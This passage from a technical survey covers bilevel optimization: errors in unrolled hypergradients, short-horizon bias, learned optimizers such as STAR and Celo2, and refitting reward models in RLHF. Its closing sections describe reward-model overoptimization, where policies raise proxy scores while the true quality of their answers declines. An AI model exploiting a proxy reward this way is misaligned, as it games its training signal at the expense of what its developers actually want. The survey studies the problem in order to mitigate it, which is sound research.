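| 0.1 | 50 | 0.99 |
| 2.1 | 10 | −1.6 |
| 2.1 | 50 | −116 |
| 2.1 | 51 | 130 |

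At ηλ = 2.1, the learner is past its stability limit of 2, and the derivative explodes along with the weights. The derivative's sign depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even. After 50 steps, the derivative has the wrong sign and is more than a hundred times too large in magnitude.

The underestimates at ηλ = 0.1 have the right sign, but they can change where the loop settles. Let f = ½(θ − 1)² + ½v², where the second term penalizes large values of the setting v. Suppose the learner always continues from its previous weights, so that θ eventually equals v. The best choice is then v = 0.5. A tuner that takes the response to be s instead of 1 stops where s(v − 1) + v = 0, at v = s/(1 + s). This gives v = 0.39 with ten unrolled steps and v = 0.09 with one. The permanent error that Zhou and colleagues proved for one-step unrolling comes from the same missing part of the response.

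In a learner with many weights, truncation mainly omits the response in flat directions. If ηλ is 1 in the steepest direction and 0.001 in a flat one, 100 steps capture the whole response in the steepest direction but less than 10% of it in the flat one. Limited memory and instability still kept runs short. According to the *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (2022), most methods unrolled only tens of steps, on problems that could take 100,000 to more than a million steps to solve fully.

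### Errors that grow while the learner converges

In the example above, v moves the minimum but does not affect the curvature. When v also changes the curvature, the error in the derivative can grow even though the learner gets steadily closer to its minimum. Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs (2026), in *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling*, bound that error after k steps by

ρ^k × (initial error in the derivative) + kρ^(k−1) Γ × (learner's initial distance from the minimum).

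Here ρ is the factor by which each step shrinks distances, and Γ reflects how much the step's derivatives vary with the weights. With ρ = 0.99, kρ^(k−1) rises to 37 at around step 100 and then falls.

A penalty on large weights produces this effect. For example, at v = 0 the loss ℓ = ½(θ − 1)² + ½vθ² has its minimum at θ = 1, and the true response of that minimum to v is −1. A learner that starts from θ = 11 with a learning rate of 0.01 covers two thirds of the distance to the minimum in 109 steps, but the unrolled response at that point is −4.35. The unrolled response takes about 900 steps to come within 1% of the true value. The error comes from the early steps, when the weight is still large and a change in the penalty moves it strongly.

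The remedy is to leave the early steps out of the derivative. Mehmood and colleagues calculate that the computation needed to run and differentiate 500 training steps would also be enough to run 800 steps and differentiate only the last 400. Starting each inner run from the previous weights has a similar effect, because the learner then begins near its minimum. Their theorem assumes that every training step brings any two sets of weights closer together. Gradient descent with a small enough step does this on a smooth, strongly convex loss, but generally not on the loss of a deep network.

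### Chaotic runs

If the factor I − ηH stretches a derivative by an average of 1% per step, the derivative grows about 21,000-fold over 1,000 steps. Neural networks often train at the edge of stability, where this factor is close to −1 in the direction of sharpest curvature, so a small change in conditions could determine whether the product of these factors shrinks or explodes.

When a run is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences grow exponentially, the final loss is an extremely jagged function of the tuner's settings, so its exact slope is useless for choosing a step of realistic length. For example, v² + 0.001 sin(10⁶v) never differs from v² by more than 0.001, but its slope swings up to 1,000 above and below the slope of v².

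*PIPPS* (2019), a paper on learning control policies, suggested that such gradients could turn the training of very deep or recurrent networks into a random walk. Clipping, which caps a gradient's length, would not solve this because the direction would still be random. *Gradients are Not All You Need* (2021) recommended black-box methods for these cases. These methods try randomly perturbed settings and move toward the ones that score better, in effect following an estimate of the slope of a smoothed objective. In the example, smoothing averages out the ripples and leaves a slope of about 2v. *Low-Variance Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with ES-Single* (2023) cites findings that the variance of exact gradients can be orders of magnitude larger than that of black-box estimates. However, black-box methods need many evaluations when there are many settings.

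Sanu and colleagues measured how hypergradient estimates degrade with run length on a small test problem whose true hypergradient they could calculate. They unrolled runs from 100 random starts at each of 225 settings. The estimates pointed in nearly the right direction for short runs but became less accurate as the runs got longer, and were eventually several orders of magnitude too large. Replacing I − ηH with I made them more stable. The inner loss contains a tangent, whose curvature grows without limit near its asymptotes, so the problem is a harsher test than its size suggests.

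Longer inner runs did reduce a different error. When Sanu and colleagues evaluated f after only a few inner steps, the setting that looked best was some distance from the true optimum, but this gap vanished once the inner run was long enough. Their method therefore starts with one or two inner steps per outer update and adds another only when progress stalls. It also continues from the previous weights, which converged faster and reached better outer values than restarting in 72 paired runs on the test problem.

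### Making training smooth enough to differentiate

Memory used to be a separate obstacle, because working backward through a run requires every intermediate state. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) save a few states and recompute the others by repeating parts of the training exactly. If a run of 10,000 steps is split into ten segments, and each segment is split into ten again until only single steps remain, the method stores roughly 40 states instead of 10,000 and takes about five times as many training steps. It handles models with billions of parameters.

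However, when Engstrom and colleagues applied this to standard training routines, the exact hypergradients were often infinite and generally unhelpful, so they changed the training itself. They first built a test of smoothness that needs three training runs: one on the original data, one with a small random change to the data, and one with twice that change. The test checks whether each weight moves in the same direction when the change is introduced and again when it is doubled. It then averages the agreement over all weights, giving more influence to those that move farther. The result lies between −1 and 1.

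On a small image classifier, widening the network, normalizing before each nonlinearity instead of after it, and scaling down the final outputs raised this score with little loss of accuracy. Higher scores also predicted that gradient steps on the training data would change the validation loss more effectively. *MAGIC* (2025) explains why smoothness matters. If a tiny change in one example's weight greatly alters the slope, no simple formula can predict the effect of a larger change.

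Engstrom and colleagues used the smoother routines to choose fine-tuning data for a 2-billion-parameter language model. The model scored 36.7% on a set of reasoning tasks, compared with 35.2% when it trained on all the data, and gained 1.3 points on a general-knowledge test. The tuner also showed signs of overfitting, because it was adjusting 270,679 example counts to lower the loss on a handful of target samples. When Engstrom and colleagues tuned a learning-rate schedule instead, the result only matched a grid search. *GUILD* (2026) computes gradients the same way to estimate how each demonstration affects a robot's final policy.

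Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, tested how much of a training run the derivative needs to cover. They trained reward models on about 155,000 human preferences and learned a weight for each example to lower the loss on science, mathematics and coding questions. Their tuner differentiated through a whole run, or through a tenth or a twentieth of it at a time. On held-out questions, the loss of a half-billion-parameter model fell from 0.663 to 0.557. Results were significantly worse with segments of about one step, which they think may explain some earlier failures of the approach. In a related test, weights learned on the small model also improved models of up to 7 billion parameters. These runs fine-tuned pretrained models, so they do not show that the method would work for pretraining.

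### Short-horizon bias

Even an exact derivative misleads the tuner if the loss is measured too early in training. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) showed in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* that a tuner judged over a few steps chooses learning rates that are far too small. This bias arises only when gradients are noisy and curvature differs between directions.

The mechanism is visible in a two-direction version of their model with curvatures of 1 and 0.01 and, as in their experiments, gradient noise whose variance equals the curvature. If the expected squared errors are 0.01 in the steep direction and 100 in the flat one, the avoidable loss is 0.505, nearly all of it in the flat direction.

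The learning rate that minimizes the loss after one step is about 0.02. It keeps the noise in the steep direction small, but shrinks the error in the flat direction by only 0.02% per step. If the tuner always chooses the best rate for the next step, the loss is still about 0.43 after 400 steps. A rate of 1 nearly doubles the loss at once, to 0.99, because steps in the steep direction now follow the noise. But it shrinks the error in the flat direction by 1% per step. After 300 steps at that rate and 100 more at 0.05, the loss is about 0.016.

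Wu and colleagues found the same pattern with 1,000 directions and 250 steps. A schedule optimized for the final loss reached a loss of 4.25, compared with 42.19 for the best fixed settings and 63.86 for the greedy schedule. Without noise, the greedy schedule matched the optimized one. They also proved that, with noise, greedy learning rates are optimal if there is only one direction or if all directions have the same curvature and noise.

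One experiment tuned how quickly the learning rate should decay in a small network trained on handwritten digits, based on the result after 100, 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 steps. At step 20,000, the schedule tuned for 100 steps gave a training loss more than a thousand times higher than the schedule tuned for all 20,000. The difference in classification errors was smaller. Tuners that adjusted the learning rate during training, based on results five steps ahead, quickly reduced it to very small values from a wide range of starting points.

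Removing the noise from the lookahead did not help. When the tuner tested all five steps on the same batch, it chose rates so large that training became unstable. The tuner needs to account for the noise in the learner's training.

Wu's model has fixed curvature, so this bias is separate from the rising sharpness that slowed the line search. Black-box estimates do not remove the bias, because the early loss is the wrong objective even when its slope is estimated accurately.

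### Selection in population-based training

Population-based training, which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2017, tunes a learner's settings without hypergradients. It trains many copies of the learner in parallel with different settings. At intervals, the algorithm replaces the weights and settings of the worst copies with those of the best, then changes the new settings slightly at random.

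Population based training shares the short-horizon bias because it selects copies by their current score. In the two-direction example, a copy with a learning rate of 1 loses to a copy with a rate of 0.02 at every comparison, however long the interval, because noise alone keeps its loss above 0.5. Its advantage appears only after someone lowers the rate. A copy with a rate of 0.2 overtakes the copy with a rate of 0.02 after about 30 steps, so longer intervals reduce the bias but do not remove it. Wu and colleagues tested only gradient-based tuners, so this calculation extends their model. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (Dalibard and Jaderberg, 2021) takes the same view of the method, describing its selection as greedy, and proposes rewarding copies for how fast they improve.

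### Architecture search that collapses onto skip connections

In differentiable architecture search (DARTS), a tuner can improve its own objective while producing worse results. The tuner designs a neural network in which each connection starts as a weighted mixture of candidate operations, such as convolutions, pooling and a skip connection, which passes its input on unchanged. The learner trains the network's weights on training data, while the tuner adjusts the mixture to lower the validation loss. At the end, the algorithm keeps only the strongest operations. Zhou and colleagues cite DARTS as a standard case of one inner step per outer step.

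*Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search* (Zela, Elsken and colleagues, 2020) found that the search often failed in this final stage. With several sets of candidate operations, the search chose mostly skip connections, and the resulting networks performed poorly even though the mixture's validation loss had kept improving.

The final networks tended to generalize badly when the validation loss had high curvature with respect to the mixture weights, as measured by the largest eigenvalue of its second-derivative matrix. A simple approximation explains why. Replacing the mixture with single operations moves the mixture weights by some distance d, and near a minimum this can raise the loss by about half the largest curvature times d². A mixture at a sharp minimum can therefore produce a poor network after the replacement.

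Zela and colleagues avoided many of the failures by stopping the search when the eigenvalue began to rise quickly. Stronger regularization of the inner training also helped, which suggests that the learner's loss surface contributes to the problem.

Short-horizon bias may explain why the tuner selects skip connections. They have no weights to train, so they are useful immediately, while a convolution becomes useful only after training. A tuner that compares the two in a half-trained network may therefore favour the skip connection. This explanation is plausible, but the eigenvalue results do not establish it.

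### When the inner problem has many solutions

A large network can usually fit its training data with many different sets of weights, so the response dθ*/dv depends on which set the learner reaches.

Consider a learner with two weights, w = (w₁, w₂), and one training example with input x and target 1. Its loss is ½(w·x − 1)². The tuner chooses the direction of x, which has length 1, to bring the trained weights as close as possible to (1, 1). If x = (1, 0), the loss is minimized at w₁ = 1 and does not depend on w₂. The matrix H therefore has a zero eigenvalue and no inverse, so the implicit formula fails. Unrolling still gives a gradient, but only for the solution that gradient descent reaches from its starting point.

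Starting from zero, gradient descent moves only along x and stops at w = x. The tuner's best setting is x = (0.71, 0.71), which leaves the weights 0.41 away from the target. If the learner instead keeps its weights when the tuner changes x, training with x = (1, 0) gives w = (1, 0), and continuing with x = (0, 1) gives w = (1, 1), exactly the target. Reaching the target depended on the sequence of settings, so retraining from zero with only the final one, x = (0, 1), gives w = (0, 1).

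Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues (2022) showed in *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* that restarting the learner can lead to a very different outcome from continuing with its old weights, and that the choice of hypergradient approximation can also change the outcome greatly. A learner that continues can absorb a surprising amount of information about the outer objective, even when the tuner controls only a few numbers. Sanu and colleagues accept this path dependence and treat the tuner's output as a schedule of settings, each suited to the learner's state at that point.

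### Guarantees without a unique solution

Most recent convergence proofs still avoid this problem by assuming a strongly convex inner loss. One reason, given by Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) in *Faster Gradient Methods for Highly-Smooth Stochastic Bilevel Optimization*, is that if the inner loss is only convex, any guarantee must depend on the number of dimensions.

Another group of proofs uses the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition,

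‖∂ℓ/∂θ‖² ≥ 2μ (ℓ − minimum of ℓ), for some μ > 0.

The condition requires a noticeable slope wherever the loss is above its minimum, but allows any number of minima. The two-weight example satisfies it with μ = 1, even though its solutions form a line. *Beyond Value Functions* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) compares six methods for inner problems that are not convex. Five rely on this condition. The sixth needs only differentiable losses, but its guarantee gives no rate of convergence.

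These proofs must also specify which inner solution they use. They usually take the optimistic one, meaning the inner solution that gives the best value of f. In the two-weight example, x = (1, 0) then counts as perfect because (1, 1) fits the data, even though training from zero would stop at (1, 0).

A penalty method finds that better solution by minimizing

f(v, θ) + γ [ℓ(v, θ) − minimum of ℓ(v, ·)]

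over both v and θ. The bracket measures how far the learner is from solving its own problem, and a large γ keeps it small. With suitable smoothness, the difference from the original problem shrinks in proportion to 1/γ. The cost is that f now influences the learner directly. If f is a validation error, the learner has partly trained on the validation data, which can no longer serve as an independent check.

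The penalty also avoids second derivatives. Chen and colleagues show that it amounts to a finite-difference estimate of the hypergradient, which compares the slopes of ℓ with respect to v after training the learner with and without a small added multiple of f. In the one-weight example with λ = 1 and f = ½(θ − 1)², adding 0.1f gives a hypergradient 9% too small. Comparing a run that adds 0.1f with one that subtracts it reduces the error to 1%. Chen and colleagues use such symmetric differences to prove faster convergence, but they still assume strong convexity.

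Training the learner twice takes a lot of compute, so Jiang and colleagues studied a shortcut that drops the correction term and uses only ∂f/∂v. This shortcut can reverse the tuner's direction. For example, if f = v² + 10θ and ℓ = (θ − v + 1)², the learner settles at θ = v − 1, so the true outer slope is 2v + 10 and the optimum is v = −5. The shortcut uses a slope of 2v and converges to v = 0, moving the wrong way whenever v is between −5 and 0. Jiang and colleagues proved that the shortcut converges properly if f is nearly flat around the inner solution, and it worked well in their experiments on fine-tuning language models.

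## Neural networks trained to be optimizers

A learned optimizer is a neural network that replaces a hand-written update rule such as Adam. Celo2, described in the first section, is one example. Each step has the form

x(t+1) = x(t) − f(z(t), u).

Here x contains the learner's weights, z(t) contains the gradients and training statistics that the network f takes as input, and u contains the weights of f itself. Researchers choose u by meta-training, adjusting it to lower the learner's average loss over many training runs. Exact hypergradients tend to explode over long runs, so recent projects mostly use black-box estimates instead.

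### Failure beyond the training horizon

Learned optimizers are usually meta-trained on much shorter runs than people want to use them for. One early optimizer beat all the traditional methods on the 100-step task it had trained on. But *Learning Gradient Descent* (2017) reports that in a 10,000-step run it stopped making progress after about 400 steps, and the loss then rose dramatically. A second optimizer, RNNprop, kept lowering the loss, but so slowly that traditional methods overtook it. *Learned Optimizers that Scale and Generalize* (2017) describes one that trained large image networks stably for 10,000 to 20,000 steps and then stalled. Changing the learner can also cause failure. The optimizer in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (2016) stopped working when the learner's activation function was changed to ReLU, a very common choice.

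An instability can go unnoticed in a short run. Suppose the optimizer multiplies the error in one direction by 1.01 at each step, starting from an error of 0.01. On a parabola of curvature 1, that error contributes less than 0.0004 to the loss after 100 steps, so it barely affects the average loss that meta-training minimizes. After 2,000 steps, the error is over 4 million.

### Bounds on the learned update

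Harrison, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2022), in *A Closer Look at Learned Optimization*, worked out when such growth occurs in a simplified setting. The learner's loss is ½(x − ξ)ᵀH(x − ξ), where H is a fixed curvature matrix and ξ is a random point that changes at every step, imitating the noise of random batches. The learned optimizer is only a matrix P that multiplies the gradient. Alongside it runs an ordinary gradient step of size α, which they call the nominal term. Without the noise, each step multiplies x by

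A = I − (αI + P)H.

Let λ_max be the largest curvature, and let H and P be symmetric, with every curvature positive. Their theorem then guarantees that no eigenvalue of A exceeds 1 in absolute value if

−α ≤ smallest eigenvalue of P, and

largest eigenvalue of P ≤ 2/λ_max − α.

If both inequalities are strict, errors shrink to zero. The lower bound prevents the combined step from going uphill, and the upper bound prevents it from overshooting.

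With one weight and H = 1, a learned P of −0.05 points slightly uphill and, on its own, multiplies the error by 1.05 at each step, or about 130-fold in 100 steps. Adding a descent term with α = 0.1 changes the factor to 0.95, so the error shrinks. But the term also lengthens steps that already point downhill, which can make a stable optimizer unstable. A learned P of 1.95 is stable on its own, with a factor of −0.95, but adding α = 0.1 changes the factor to −1.05. The term therefore lowers the upper bound on P for stability from 2 to 1.9.

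The conditions are sufficient, but some good optimizers violate them. For example, with curvatures of 20 and 1 and no descent term, the best P uses a step size of 0.05 in the steep direction and 1 in the flat one, which removes all the error in one step. Its largest eigenvalue is 1, ten times the permitted maximum of 0.1.

Eigenvalues within the bounds do not guarantee stability if P is not symmetric, and a neural network's update need not be symmetric. For example, let P have rows (0.1, 10) and (0, 0.2), and let H have rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). The eigenvalues of P are 0.1 and 0.2, well inside the bounds, but each step multiplies some errors by about −4.3.

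### How an unstable run spoils meta-training

Instability in the learner's run also damages the gradient that should correct it. In the one-weight case, the error after t steps is Aᵗx(0), so the loss is ½A²ᵗx(0)². Its derivative with respect to P is

−t A²ᵗ⁻¹ x(0)².

For x(0) = 1 and t = 100, the derivative is about −0.004 when A = 0.95 and −1.65 million when A = 1.05. The sign is right, since raising P would help, but an outer step proportional to the second value would send P far past its upper bound. If the starting point varies from run to run, the derivative's standard deviation grows at the same rate as its size. Harrison and colleagues show that in the general case, too, the expected size and variance of the gradient diverge for long runs.

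In a test problem with two weights, values of α inside the stability bounds reduced the variance of the outer gradient for every run length, and reduced it most for long runs. Meta-training came close to the best result in under 1,000 outer steps with a well-chosen α, but took up to 100 times as many steps or failed completely with a poorly chosen one.

### The stabilized optimizer of 2022

Harrison and colleagues then modified an existing learned optimizer, a network of 197 weights that processes each of the learner's weights separately. They added a descent term built from Adam and several momentum averages. The network can scale this term by a positive factor but cannot reverse it. If the network could not scale the term, it would have to cancel an unwanted one through its other output, and a 10% error in that output would leave a tenth of the term in place.

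They also applied heavy weight decay to the optimizer's own weights (a form of leakage), which keeps its outputs small and so helps satisfy the upper bound. Finally, they divided the learned output by a running estimate of the gradient's size. In the quadratic analysis, this corresponds to dividing by the square root of the curvature, which changes the bound from 2/λ_max to 2/√λ_max. When the largest curvature is 100, the limit rises from 0.02 to 0.2.

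The resulting optimizer, called STAR, learned from the single task of training a small network for 2,000 steps on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. The unmodified optimizer diverged when run for longer than that, while STAR stayed stable for almost 100 times as many steps. STAR also trained a transformer language model with 175 times as many parameters as the small network, for 5 times as many steps. On this and three other unfamiliar tasks, the unmodified optimizer diverged, but STAR performed about as well as a tuned Adam, provided the experimenters chose a suitable weight decay.

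The theorem does not cover STAR, because STAR's learned term is a nonlinear network, its running averages are part of the system whose stability matters, and the curvature of a real learner changes during training. The evidence for STAR therefore comes from the experiments.

### Meta-training at large scale

In the same year, Google researchers tried to make a learned optimizer reliable by meta-training it on a broad range of tasks. The optimizer in *VeLO* (2022) was trained on thousands of tasks, using about 4,000 TPU-months of computation, and was meant to need no tuning. In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) tested it on an independent benchmark and found that it had a critical setting that needed tuning for each problem, did not necessarily find better solutions than competing optimizers, and did not reduce the training loss faster. Moudgil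 and colleagues also report that it failed to generalize to learners with more than 600 million parameters.

### Learned optimizers in 2026

In Celo2, which Moudgil and colleagues designed, the main safeguard is to rescale each update. After the network computes an update for a weight matrix, the program divides it by its root-mean-square size and multiplies it by a step size that the user has chosen. Whatever the network outputs, the weights cannot move farther during a run than the sum of the step sizes, apart from weight decay. This rules out the exponential growth of the earlier examples. An update in the wrong direction can still raise the loss. Steps of constant length also cannot settle at a minimum, so the user has to supply a schedule that shrinks them.

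Celo2 trained an image classifier on ImageNet and stayed stable for 50,000 steps, 25 times the longest run in its meta-training. It outperformed a tuned AdamW (Adam with weight decay applied separately) and reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps. VeLO's meta-training had included runs of 200,000 steps and this type of classifier.

The comparison with the hand-written optimizer Muon was closer. On a 124-million-parameter language model, Celo2 reached a validation loss of 3.368 and Muon 3.356. With a scaling factor of 0.2 taken from Muon, Celo2 performed practically the same. Users still have to find the stability limit themselves. Moudgil and colleagues tried seven step sizes for each task, and the largest generally did worse than a slightly smaller one.

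Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, changed the meta-training instead. Ordinary meta-training restarts every run from random weights, so it spends most of its computation on early steps that the optimizer already handles well. Their method, ELO, saves the learner's state at the point of lowest loss, just before the run stalls or diverges, and starts most later runs from there. Increasing the share of resumed runs from 10% to 90% raised the latest step reached in meta-training from 5,153 to 91,221. They settled on 80%, so a 50,000-step run may no longer exceed the training horizon.

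When used alone, such frequent resuming of runs made meta-training unstable, and the outer gradients became much larger and noisier, as the quadratic analysis would predict. ELO therefore begins by applying only the updates of a hand-written optimizer while the network learns to imitate them, then gradually shifts the weight to the network's own updates. The hand-written optimizer acts much like Harrison's descent term, except that it is no longer used by the end of meta-training.

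| Task | AdamW | Celo2 | Celo2 with ELO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet accuracy | 75.8% | 75.8% | 76.1% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet accuracy | 74.0% | 75.9% | 76.4% |

Celo2 trained with ELO also beat AdamW and Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters. At 1.3 billion parameters, it still beat AdamW but lost to Muon. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimizers carry over to larger models less well than strong hand-written ones, and attribute this to meta-training on only four tiny image tasks.

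### Learned update rules in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a harder test because the learner's data change along with its policy. *Can Learned Optimization Make Reinforcement Learning Less Difficult?* (Goldie, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gave a learned optimizer inputs related to this shifting data and to the gradual loss of the ability to learn. After meta-training on one environment or a small set, the optimizer matched or beat traditional ones.

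Other researchers meta-learn a rule that sets the agent's training targets, and leave the weight changes to a standard optimizer. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) meta-trained such a rule on toy environments and transferred it to Atari games. Its successor, DiscoRL, published in *Nature* in 2025, is a network that takes in an agent's actions, rewards and predictions and outputs targets for the agent's policy and predictions. The agent trains toward those targets, and the network is trained with hypergradients taken through the agent's updates. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) reports that the rule outperformed or rivalled leading hand-designed algorithms on several benchmarks. It also worked in environments outside its meta-training, and for agents with many more parameters and much more data.

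*GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) reports that DiscoRL's agents ran for 20 million to 200 million steps during meta-training, and that the published Atari evaluation gave each agent 200 million. Unless the two counts use different units, the headline Atari scores measure the rule's performance within its training horizon.

Gaspard independently tested the released rule, Disco103, on six human-designed tasks with small agents and only 4 million steps. On average, Disco103 scored higher than DQN, a standard algorithm from 2015, on two tasks and lower on four. On Breakout it scored 1.55, compared with 9.18 for DQN and 1.42 for a rule with random weights. Agents using Disco103 mostly learned too slowly rather than becoming unstable. The test was much shorter than the agent lifetimes used to train the rule, so it provides little evidence about long runs.

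Gaspard also meta-trained a new rule on 16 randomly generated games, with lifetimes of at most 1 million steps. Over 4 million steps on the human-designed tasks, its agents kept improving on some games. In the lunar-landing task, their average score rose from −53 at 500,000 steps to 47 at the end. But results varied widely between agents. On Space Invaders, three of the five agents came near DQN's average, while two finished below agents trained by the random rule. DQN's average was higher on all six tasks.

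Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, trained Disco103 agents alongside partners that were also learning. In a short navigation experiment, the team's score rose by 1.07, but the Disco103 agents scored 0.12 lower than before when paired with their partners' original, untrained versions. In runs eight times longer, Disco103 overtook a hand-designed algorithm that had led at first. Short tests can therefore rank a learned rule incorrectly even when training does not diverge.

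### Building stability in or training for it

Harrison's experiment is the cleanest evidence for building stability into the architecture, because both optimizers trained on the same task and only the unmodified one diverged. Celo2's success against VeLO looks more dramatic but is harder to interpret, because Moudgil and colleagues tuned Celo2's step size for each task, while VeLO set its own. Celo2 also uses Muon's processing step for weight matrices and Adam for biases and similar parameters.

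In their tests of single components on a 30-million-parameter language model, task augmentation mattered more than normalizing the output. Removing the normalization raised the validation loss from 3.81 to 3.96. Removing task augmentation, which randomly rescales the learner's weights during meta-training to imitate a wider range of tasks, raised it to 4.42. Adding normalization only after meta-training gave 3.99, slightly worse than leaving it out, so the network has to be meta-trained with normalization to benefit from it. These figures measure the quality of the final model, not stability.

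Huang and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for better meta-training. They used a simple learned optimizer from the same family as the one Harrison modified, without Celo2's normalization. After ordinary meta-training, it trained a ViT-B/16 image classifier to 32.1% accuracy. After ELO, the same optimizer architecture reached 75.2%, more than AdamW. ELO took under five hours on one GPU, so longer runs and a good teacher made up for much of the breadth that VeLO had gained through computation.

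A limit on step length holds for every input, including those that never arose in meta-training, but it does not ensure a good direction. Meta-training improves the direction, though reliably only in situations like those it covered. An optimizer meant for long, unfamiliar runs needs both, and neither yet has a convergence proof for deep networks.

The successful designs of 2026 also let the network control less. Celo2's predecessor failed on large tasks, which Moudgil and colleagues attribute to its having learned the step-size schedule along with the update rule. *PyLO* (2025) likewise found that learned optimizers improve substantially when users add hand-written schedules and weight decay. Learning a schedule that works across tasks remains an open problem.

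## Learned rewards and judges that are refitted as the policy changes

Developers usually freeze a learned optimizer before applying it to new tasks, but a reward model may need refitting during training because it can fail when the policy changes. Anderson gave the same reason for refitting plant models, since a model fitted under one controller can fail under the next.

### Two plants that look alike until the controller changes

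The plants 1/(s + 1) and 1/((s + 1)(0.1s + 1)) differ only by a lag of 0.1 time units. Without feedback, they respond almost identically. When the input steps from 0 to 1, both outputs rise to 1 and never differ by more than 0.08.

Suppose a controller now sets the input to 100 times the difference between the reference and the output. Without the lag, the model has a single pole at −101, so the output should move smoothly to its new value within a few hundredths of a time unit. With the lag, the poles are −5.5 ± 31.3i. The output overshoots by 58% and then oscillates, and its transients fade about 18 times more slowly. A further lag of 0.02, even harder to notice without feedback, would make the loop unstable at any gain above 67.

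Feedback can also make different systems behave almost alike. Without feedback, the output of 1/(s + 1) settles under a constant input, while that of 1/s grows forever. With a feedback gain of 100, their closed-loop poles are nearly identical, at −101 and −100. Whether a model is accurate enough therefore depends on the controller that will use it.

The usual remedy is to change the controller in small steps. Engineers fit a model of the plant with the present controller running, raise the gain a little, compare the real loop with the model's prediction, and fit the model again. At a gain of 5, the plant with the 0.1 lag overshoots by about 4%, while the simpler model predicts no overshoot, so the engineers discover the missing lag from a harmless error.

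Measurements on the running loop can also show how large the next step may be. If P is the plant, C the present controller and ΔC the proposed change, then

1 + P(C + ΔC) = (1 + PC)(1 + ΔC · P/(1 + PC)).

The left side determines the new loop's poles. Because the present loop is stable, the small-gain theorem implies that a stable change ΔC keeps it stable if the size of ΔC · P/(1 + PC) is below 1 at every frequency. Engineers can measure P/(1 + PC) without a model of P, because it is the present loop's response to a signal added at the plant's input. For the plant with both lags, under this test, the gain can rise by up to 2 when it is 1, by about 10 when it is 30, and by about 2.5 when it is 60.

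Neural networks in control loops have the same problem. *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (Lippi, 2026) analyses a network that learns from a plant's recorded behaviour and then helps control it. An error in the network pushes the plant away from the states on which the network trained. If the loop retains 90% of a deviation at each step, a constant push of 0.1 per step eventually shifts the state by 1. Lippi keeps a conventional controller running while the network learns slowly, with a step size below 2 divided by the largest curvature of its loss. In simulation, this prevented the divergence that occurred with a frozen network. The proof assumes that the plant has settled before each update, so it does not establish how slow the learning has to be.

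### Optimizing against a fixed reward model

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B as 1/(1 + exp(r_B − r_A)), where r_A and r_B are the answers' scores. Fitting adjusts the scores so that these probabilities match recorded choices between answers from an early policy. Training then moves the policy toward high-scoring answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that such answers may have been rare or absent in the data used for fitting.

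Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the resulting decline in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of those labels. Finally, they optimized policies against the proxies and tracked the proxy and gold scores.

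They measured how far each policy had moved by its KL divergence from the starting policy, the average log-ratio of the two policies' probabilities for the new policy's answers. With d as the square root of that divergence, the gold score followed

d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The gold score of the kept answer peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, while the proxy score keeps rising. The experimenters chose the formula behind these values using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000.

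Random error in the proxy cannot fully explain the decline. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the true reward, then the true reward rises on average by half as much as the proxy score, and never falls as the proxy score rises. The proxy's errors must therefore have had some other pattern, such as being worse for the unusual answers that optimization finds.

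More comparisons reduced the problem, but Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for their effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one for a simplified model in which answers have independent, normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a permitted divergence of K, the average gain cannot exceed

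σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The data limit arises because an answer that appears in no comparison looks average. A policy can at best pick the best of the 2M or fewer answers that do appear, and the expected maximum of many normal draws grows very slowly. With p = 1, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises this limit by only 21%.

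The same form fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, explaining 97% to 99% of the variation. It suggests letting K grow only logarithmically with the amount of data. But those experiments used best-of-n sampling and a similar reweighting method. Reinforcement learning needs far more divergence for the same gain, so K can't be applied directly as its limit. The theorem also requires that the compared pairs be chosen without knowledge of their rewards. Refitting on an improved policy's answers breaks that condition, so the theorem does not establish how much refitting can help.

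### Refitting with fresh judgements

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* compared ways of refitting over four rounds. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 million or 160 million. A 7-billion-parameter gold model supplied the labels. Each round consisted of collecting preferences on 1,000 instructions, fitting a new reward model and training the policy for 6,000 steps.

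After one round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's divergence passed about 200 nats. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at high divergence, provided the policy restarted from its original weights each round. Training each reward model on the data from all rounds worked best. Using only the newest data, or a sample of constant size, gave smaller gains. Averaging the successive reward models did no better than using the latest one, but combining their scores worked nearly as well as training on all the data when the reward models were larger.

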